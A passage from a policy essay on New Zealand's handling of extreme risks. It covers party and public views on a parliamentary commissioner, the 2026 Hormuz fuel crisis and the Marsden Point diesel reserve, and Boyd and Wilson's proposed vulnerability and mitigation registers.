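The law allows DPMC to deliver the first single briefing as late as 31 May 2029, eleven months after the mid-term date that Parliament's rules committee had recommended and probably only a few months before the next election. The Governance and Administration Committee recommended that its successor in the new Parliament review the change after that briefing appears. If DPMC takes until the deadline, the successor may be close to dissolution before it can start the review.

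## Public opinion, the 2026 fuel crisis and the renewed call for a commissioner

### What the parties said in 2023

By custom, Parliament creates a new officer only when the parties agree, so a commissioner for extreme risks would need support from almost all of them. A few months before the 2023 election, Wilson, Broadbent and colleagues (2023), in *Where do the parties stand?*, asked the five parties then in Parliament whether they would favour introducing a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The question referred to the American law of 2022 and gave climate change, nuclear war and out-of-control AI as examples of what such an Act could cover. The researchers also asked the parties for policies that would make New Zealand more resilient to long-term global risks.

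| Party | An Act like the American one | Resilience to global risks |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Did not answer directly | Climate change, infrastructure, cyberattacks |
| Greens | No plans for one | Climate change, pandemics, other environmental disasters |
| Te Pāti Māori (the Māori Party) | Would consider it | Climate change, inequality, military neutrality |
| National | No plans for one | Economic growth, to pay for infrastructure and services |
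| ACT | Did not answer directly | Infrastructure that can withstand storms |

No party expressed concern about out-of-control AI, though the question had mentioned it. ACT replied that it had no views on nuclear war or AI, which Wilson and his co-authors found refreshingly transparent. They thought National's answer was the most simplistic of the five. National had a point, since a richer country can afford more spare equipment and bigger stockpiles, but money helps less when no other country has diesel to sell.

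Short answers to a questionnaire are a weak guide to how members would vote. The question was also about a law requiring risk assessments, which a party could reject and still want a commissioner. The answers, given a few months after Cyclone Gabrielle, suggest that the parties thought mostly about storms and climate change. The Productivity Commission, which advised the government on economic policy, had shown more interest in a new office, recommending a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in a 2023 report on persistent disadvantage.

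### Public support for plans and for an agency

The public seems more supportive than the parties. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, by Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, describes a representative survey of 1,012 adults in July 2024. In the survey, 66% were in favour of the government developing specific plans for extreme risks (95% confidence interval 63–70%), and 60% were in favour of what Carbon News, a New Zealand news service, described as "a dedicated commission or agency to monitor and report on extreme risks" (interval 56–63%).

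Opposition ranged from 8% to 15%, and about a quarter of respondents were neutral or unsure. Support for plans increased with age, education, income and trust in scientists, and people who trusted scientists were also more likely to want an agency. Kerr and his colleagues found no significant differences by gender, ethnicity or political orientation. The lack of a political divide is encouraging for a proposal that needs cross-party agreement, but a sample of about a thousand could easily miss a gap of a few percentage points between left and right.

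The survey question used the phrase "commission or agency" and did not mention an officer of Parliament. That phrase would cover a unit in DPMC, an independent Crown entity like the Climate Change Commission, or Gluckman and Bardsley's risk office under the Auditor-General. Kerr and his colleagues suggest that New Zealand could share the agency with Australia, which would be odd for an officer of one country's Parliament.

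The survey also didn't include a cost. This may not matter much for the office alone, because NZ$5 million a year is about NZ$1 per New Zealander. But the precautions the office recommended could cost far more. A NZ$500 million programme would cost about NZ$100 per person, and the survey doesn't show how many people would still support it at that price. Wilson said that "public opinion is clear", according to the University of Otago. It is fairly clear that most people want planning, but there is much less evidence that they want this particular office.

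### What DPMC's survey covers

DPMC has commissioned four surveys on national risks since 2022. For the latest, the *2026 National Risks Public Survey* (2026), Ipsos questioned 1,000 people between 15 February and 15 March 2026. Only 35% agreed that government agencies share enough information about significant hazards, up from 30% in 2024. The share wanting more information rose from 61% to 66%, and 54% knew where to find it. These answers support Boyd and Wilson's case for a more open risk register, but wanting more information does not necessarily mean wanting a commissioner.

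Respondents considered 14 hazards:

- severe weather and flooding, earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanic activity, wildfires, droughts, and natural disasters in general
- epidemics, outbreaks of pests and agricultural diseases, and large-scale loss of biodiversity
- infrastructure failures, financial crises, space weather, and accidental releases of radioactive material.

None of the items covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics, uncontrolled AI or asteroids. The volcanic item covers only activity in New Zealand, so it leaves out a distant eruption that dims the sun. The epidemic item refers to "another major health epidemic", which probably made most people think of Covid-19 rather than something ten times as deadly.

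Ipsos asked another 1,000 people about a separate list of 18 security threats, which included some of the missing subjects. Of these people, 77% thought a nuclear, biological or chemical attack somewhere in the world was a real threat within 12 months, and 72% thought the same of a breakdown in access to critical goods because of rising tensions between countries. People felt worse informed about threats than about hazards. Only 18% thought agencies shared enough information on national security, and 25% knew where to look for it. Just 30% were confident that agencies could protect New Zealand from a nuclear, biological or chemical attack, the lowest figure for any threat or hazard.

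The survey measures how likely people think each event is, so it can't show how much they would want the government to spend on an unlikely but enormous one. It is better at tracking changes in concern. The share who saw another epidemic as a real threat within a year fell from 81% in 2022 to 68% in 2026, probably as memories of Covid-19 faded. Worry about trade grew over the same period, with a breakdown in access to critical goods rising from 19th in the combined ranking of threats and hazards in 2024 to the top ten in 2026. Ipsos reported that only 17% of respondents answered on or after 28 February, the day war in Iran cut off much of the world's oil, so most of this concern came before the fuel crisis.

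### What New Zealand knew about its fuel

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched large-scale strikes inside Iran. Iran replied with missiles and drones and announced that it was closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf. Ship traffic at first fell without stopping completely, according to the foreign ministry (MFAT) in *Trade and economic implications of the Iran conflict*. By 6 March traffic had almost stopped. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade normally passes through the strait, and around 80% of the crude goes to Asian refineries, according to the business ministry (MBIE) in *Impact of the Middle East conflict on our fuel security* (2026).

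New Zealand has imported all its refined fuel since the Marsden Point refinery closed in 2022. In 2023 about 70% of it came from Singapore and South Korea, according to an official study quoted in Samoa News Hub's *NZ fuel stocks hold but the supply chain remains exposed* (2026). If the refinery had stayed open, the country could have bought crude oil from outside the Middle East and refined it at home while Asian governments were restricting exports of finished fuel. This would not have solved the supply problem, because the refinery would still have needed crude, some of which New Zealand used to buy from the Middle East.

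The Planning Council's nuclear war study had already warned about diesel in 1987. In 2023 the Aotearoa NZ Catastrophe Resilience Project (NZCat), led by Boyd and Wilson, published a report on how New Zealand could survive a nuclear war or another global catastrophe. It identified liquid fuel as the country's most critical strategic vulnerability in a major global conflict. New Zealand grows more than enough food for its people but harvests, processes and transports it with imported fuel. The report also recommended a parliamentary commissioner.

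*From Technocracy to Democracy* (Boyd and Wilson, 2026) says that MFAT "modelled this scenario explicitly in July 2025", after a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. MFAT's report from that month, *NZ economy not immune to conflict in the Middle East* (2025), correctly traced how a crisis in the strait would affect New Zealand through Asian refineries. New Zealand's four main suppliers bought almost 80% of their imported crude from countries around the Persian Gulf. But the report covered prices, exports, interest rates and the exchange rate, and did not consider what would happen if New Zealand could not buy enough diesel. It cited analysts who thought oil could approach US$100 a barrel, and ended by saying that the risks seemed to be easing.

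If this is the modelling that Boyd and Wilson have in mind, they overstate it. The report would have led readers to expect expensive petrol, but it did not cover who would get diesel first. Boyd and Wilson came closer in their own analysis of a government-commissioned 2025 fuel security study. They estimated that fuel already in the country could last about 160 days in a catastrophe if only essential services received it. They say the official study had obscured this finding.

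### The plans and stocks that existed

The government had begun to act before the war, though slowly. Since January 2025 importers have had to hold at least 28 days' supply of petrol, 24 of jet fuel and 21 of diesel. According to Carbon News, the diesel minimum was to rise to 28 days, but not until July 2028. The rules count fuel on ships in New Zealand's waters as well as fuel on land.

New Zealand also held "oil tickets", contracts that entitle it to emergency barrels from the United States, Britain and Japan. These are cheaper than storage tanks but less dependable, because a worldwide shortage would also affect the countries supplying the oil. In the University of Auckland's *Global oil chokepoint shows up fragile fuel security* (2026), published a week after the strikes, a commentator warned that the tickets "are worth less than they appear" if the strait stays closed and those countries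 are under stress too.

The National Fuel Plan of 2020 listed critical users of fuel, and the government published a broader fuel security plan in November 2025, about three months before the war. Boyd and Wilson call the 2025 plan a first step that came too late to make much difference. They say the country still lacked an agreed way to ration fuel, an order of priority among critical users, and thresholds for deciding when to act. The Wise Response Society, a campaign group, made a similar complaint on 9 March in *Hormuz Crisis Deepens* (2026), arguing that if ministers had a rationing plan, they had not discussed it with the public.

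### The crisis and the government's response

Petrol reached NZ$3 a litre within days and some stations ran dry, according to Boyd and Wilson. In mid-March Finance Minister Nicola Willis said the country had around 50 days of supply, including fuel on ships already on their way, so the stations probably ran dry more because of hurried buying or slow deliveries than because of a national shortage. The outlook was still worrying because China had asked its refiners to suspend fuel exports, Thailand had moved to ban oil exports, and South Korea planned to limit its own (1News, *Willis outlines 'worst-case scenario' for NZ if Middle East war drags on*, 2026).

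The government's contingency plan began with monitoring and voluntary fuel savings. investingLive's *New Zealand prepares fuel contingency plan as Hormuz risks threaten supply* reported that the country then had about 49 days' supply of petrol and 46 of diesel, and that fuel companies were confident of deliveries until the end of May. The government also opened a "tip line" for people to report obstacles to an efficient response. MBIE published Twomey and West's *Fuel Supply Disruption*, a consultants' study of how diesel supplies could fail, which treats higher prices as the most immediate effect of a closure. Officials sent ministers fortnightly updates on cargoes, crude deliveries to Asian refineries and prices, the three themes in MBIE's *Global supply update insights for New Zealand for 23 June 2026* (2026).

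The largest physical measure was a diesel reserve at Marsden Point. The government approved up to NZ$21.6 million to refurbish two old tanks with room for 93 million litres. The work was finished by early June, according to the New Zealand Government's *Government welcomes new diesel storage* (2026), and the first shipment arrived later that month. Z Energy, a fuel retailer, owns and manages the diesel, and the government decides when to release it. In July, Willis said tensions had eased somewhat but supply chains remained vulnerable, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand activates strategic diesel reserve amid supply risks* (2026).

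The relief was brief, because renewed fighting later in July pushed petrol back up to NZ$3 a litre, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Petrol prices climb back to $3 a litre amid renewed Middle East conflict*. In September the newspaper reported a higher risk to supplies, and in October the government extended the agreement with Z Energy until August 2027. In the New Zealand Government's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026), Associate Energy Minister Shane Jones described supplies as consistent. If no one has needed the diesel by August, Z Energy will gradually absorb it into its ordinary stocks, so without another extension the country will lose its reserve about 18 months after the crisis began.

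The reserve holds about nine days of normal diesel use. How much protection that gives depends on which disruption the government has in mind. Boyd and Wilson contrast a 10% cut in fuel for six months with a complete loss for a year. The first would leave the country short by

0.10 × 182 days ≈ 18 days of normal use.

| Loss of diesel imports | Shortfall, in days of normal use | Share the reserve would cover |
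|---|---|---|
| 10% for six months | 18 | About half |
| 50% for six months | 91 | 10% |
| 100% for a year | 365 | 2.5% |

The government could reasonably call the reserve a useful precaution against the first of these, but it would make little difference against the last without strict rationing. Even Boyd and Wilson's estimate of 160 days, which assumes that only essential services get fuel, is less than half a year.

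### The proposals of April and May 2026

Boyd and Wilson's article of 30 April 2026 argued that the fuel crisis was a symptom of a wider failure to prepare. They said the government waited until the crisis had begun to measure how much fuel essential services needed, set priorities among them, inform the public and ask outsiders for ideas. They wanted it to take these steps in advance for food, communications and other necessities.

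They blame three failures in risk assessment. Official assessments omit global catastrophes and rest on assumptions that the public has never seen or approved, two failures that their earlier research also identified. The third is that governments ask only whether they coped with the last crisis, not how much worse it would have had to be to overwhelm them. For the fuel crisis, governments would need to ask what would have happened if the war had destroyed most of the Middle East's oil infrastructure, or if the strait had stayed closed for two years. Asking such questions makes a government less likely to assume that it was well prepared when it was only lucky.

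Their main proposal is to replace the usual list of hazards with two public registers. A National Vulnerability Register would list the country's essential needs and how easily each could be lost. Dependence on fuel would be a single entry, because a war, a solar storm or a pandemic could each cut off imports. A National Mitigation Register would list possible remedies, such as local biofuel production, and their costs. A reader could compare building diesel tanks with building a biofuel refinery, or with spending the same money on medicines.

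The fuel crisis is good evidence for the vulnerability register. The NZCat researchers were mainly concerned with nuclear war, but a conventional war in the Gulf exposed the weakness they had identified, dependence on imported fuel. Forecasting the cause would have been much harder than noticing the dependence. The register would also let officials add up the chances of every event that could stop fuel imports.

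But officials would still have to consider causes. If a solar storm knocked out the electricity grid, full diesel tanks would be of little use until someone found a way to pump the fuel out. Officials would have weeks of warning in a blockade, while the last ships arrived, but none before an electromagnetic pulse. A precaution can therefore work well against one cause and fail against another under the same entry. Boyd and Wilson accept that officials would still need detailed studies of hazards to compile the register. It would be sensible to list the likely causes and durations beside each vulnerability.

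Boyd and Wilson also want the public to contribute. Businesses, researchers and campaign groups would submit analyses, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, would help sort them into options so that officials need not read every submission. Citizens' assemblies would then debate the trade-offs. Boyd and Wilson complain that infrastructure lobbyists often make the most detailed submissions on resilience. An open platform might reduce that advantage, but it could also let a lobbyist generate many plausible submissions quickly. Someone would have to check who had sent the submissions and whether the models had summarised them accurately.

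To support this approach, Boyd and Wilson cite their analysis of Covid-19, in which more democratic island nations had fewer excess deaths. That is a reason to value democracy, but the analysis compares whole political systems. It doesn't show how many lives a public register would save in a country like New Zealand, which already has elections and a free press.

The parliamentary commissioner would oversee all this. The role proposed in 2026 is narrower than the 2021 version, which included funding research and criticising other countries' policies. The commissioner would examine the assumptions behind official assessments, make sure the assessments covered global catastrophes, judge whether public involvement was genuine, and report on whether New Zealand was prepared for the next crisis. This is closer to the work of an ordinary watchdog, so it fits Parliament's criteria for its officers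 better, although the duty to promote public engagement might still look too much like advocacy.

### Whether a commissioner would have changed the outcome

In a press release in May, Boyd said "The failure is not a failure of foresight. It is an institutional failure", according to Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*. He is right that the dependence on imported fuel was foreseen, since researchers and officials had described it repeatedly, but the shortage itself was less well foreseen. MFAT had forecast higher prices in its report, and only a few people outside government had worked out what a long interruption would do to essential services. The institutions had not simply failed either. The government had introduced minimum stocks and published a plan, though it had given itself until 2028 to raise the diesel minimum.

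The diesel reserve is the clearest example of what earlier action could have achieved. The tanks were in service just over three months after the government approved the money. If ministers had approved it by mid-November 2025, the month the government published its fuel security plan, New Zealand could have had the tanks ready when the war began and filled them at peacetime prices. The obstacle was getting a decision, because the tanks already existed and the cost of NZ$21.6 million was only a little over NZ$4 per person.

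If Parliament had appointed a commissioner in 2022, the commissioner would probably have examined fuel, since the NZCat team did so in 2023 with far fewer powers. The commissioner could have required officials to hand over their figures on stocks and essential uses. The resulting report would have gone to a select committee, and ministers would have had to respond publicly to the committee's recommendations. The NZCat researchers could publish their findings but could not require ministers to respond.

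It is harder to say what ministers would have done. Before February 2026 a diesel reserve would have been an expense with no visible benefit, and the Climate Change Commission's experience shows that a government can go a long time without acting on specific public warnings. In the same press release, Wilson said that what had been missing was "the political will". If so, a commissioner could have embarrassed ministers but could not have made them willing to act. Ministers could have agreed more easily to a rationing plan, because it costs little and officials had already listed the critical users. My best guess is that a commissioner might have secured such a plan, and would have had a smaller chance of securing a diesel reserve.

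Even complete success would not have spared New Zealand most of the cost of the crisis so far. World markets set the price of fuel, so petrol would have reached about NZ$3 a litre even with a diesel reserve. The country had around 50 days of supply in March and consistent supplies in October, so extra stocks would have served mainly as insurance. Clear rules and better information might have prevented some pumps from running dry. The benefit would have been far greater if the strait had closed completely and Asian governments had kept their fuel at home.

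### Official risk work at the end of 2026

Boyd and Wilson call DPMC's public list of national risks "woefully inadequate" compared with the classified assessment, partly because it does not list the preparations that are still missing. For example, it shows which ministry is responsible for space weather but not how long a damaged power grid would take to repair.

Planning for catastrophes has at least become part of DPMC's official work. The hazards briefing of November 2025 made it a priority for the following year, and Ipsos lists "Catastrophic Event Planning" among the projects that the 2026 survey informs. It is unclear from the name whether officials are planning for a nuclear winter or a very large earthquake in Wellington.

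Official work treats AI mainly as a security threat. The 2026 survey groups it with deepfakes and autonomous weapons under "emerging technology". Of those asked, 81% saw emerging technology as a real threat within a year, and only 33% were confident that agencies could protect New Zealand from it. These figures are little evidence of fear of an AI catastrophe, since someone worried about a faked video of a politician would give the same answer as someone worried about human extinction. Neither the national risk register nor the survey has a separate entry for an AI system that escapes human control, so no agency has clear responsibility for that risk.

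### The parties after the 2026 election

Boyd and Wilson hoped that voters would demand a commissioner in the election year. The fuel crisis gave campaigners an opportunity, but many of them wanted other remedies. In *Which political parties have a credible fuel crisis response plan*, Greenpeace asked the parties to support rooftop solar power and batteries, ban seabed mining to make room for offshore wind, and move freight onto rail. These measures would reduce the country's dependence on imported fuel over many years, whatever interrupted the supply, but they would not determine who gets the remaining diesel in the first month of a shortage.

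At the final election debate, a co-leader of the Greens said New Zealanders "desperately deserve" a cross-party agreement on adapting to climate change, according to interest.co.nz's *Politicians weigh in on insurance at final election debate*. A commissioner for extreme risks would also need cross-party agreement, but most voters think much less about extreme risks than about climate change.

The election made agreement between parties more necessary. The governing parties, National, ACT and New Zealand First, won 65 of the 130 seats (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58, and the centrist Opportunity Party won the other seven. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon needed Opportunity's support to stay in power, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final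 count* (2026). Opportunity could therefore ask for a commissioner as part of a deal, but the other parties would still have to accept the new office. Two of the seven parties now in Parliament, Opportunity and New Zealand First, were not among those that answered the 2023 questions about catastrophic risk.
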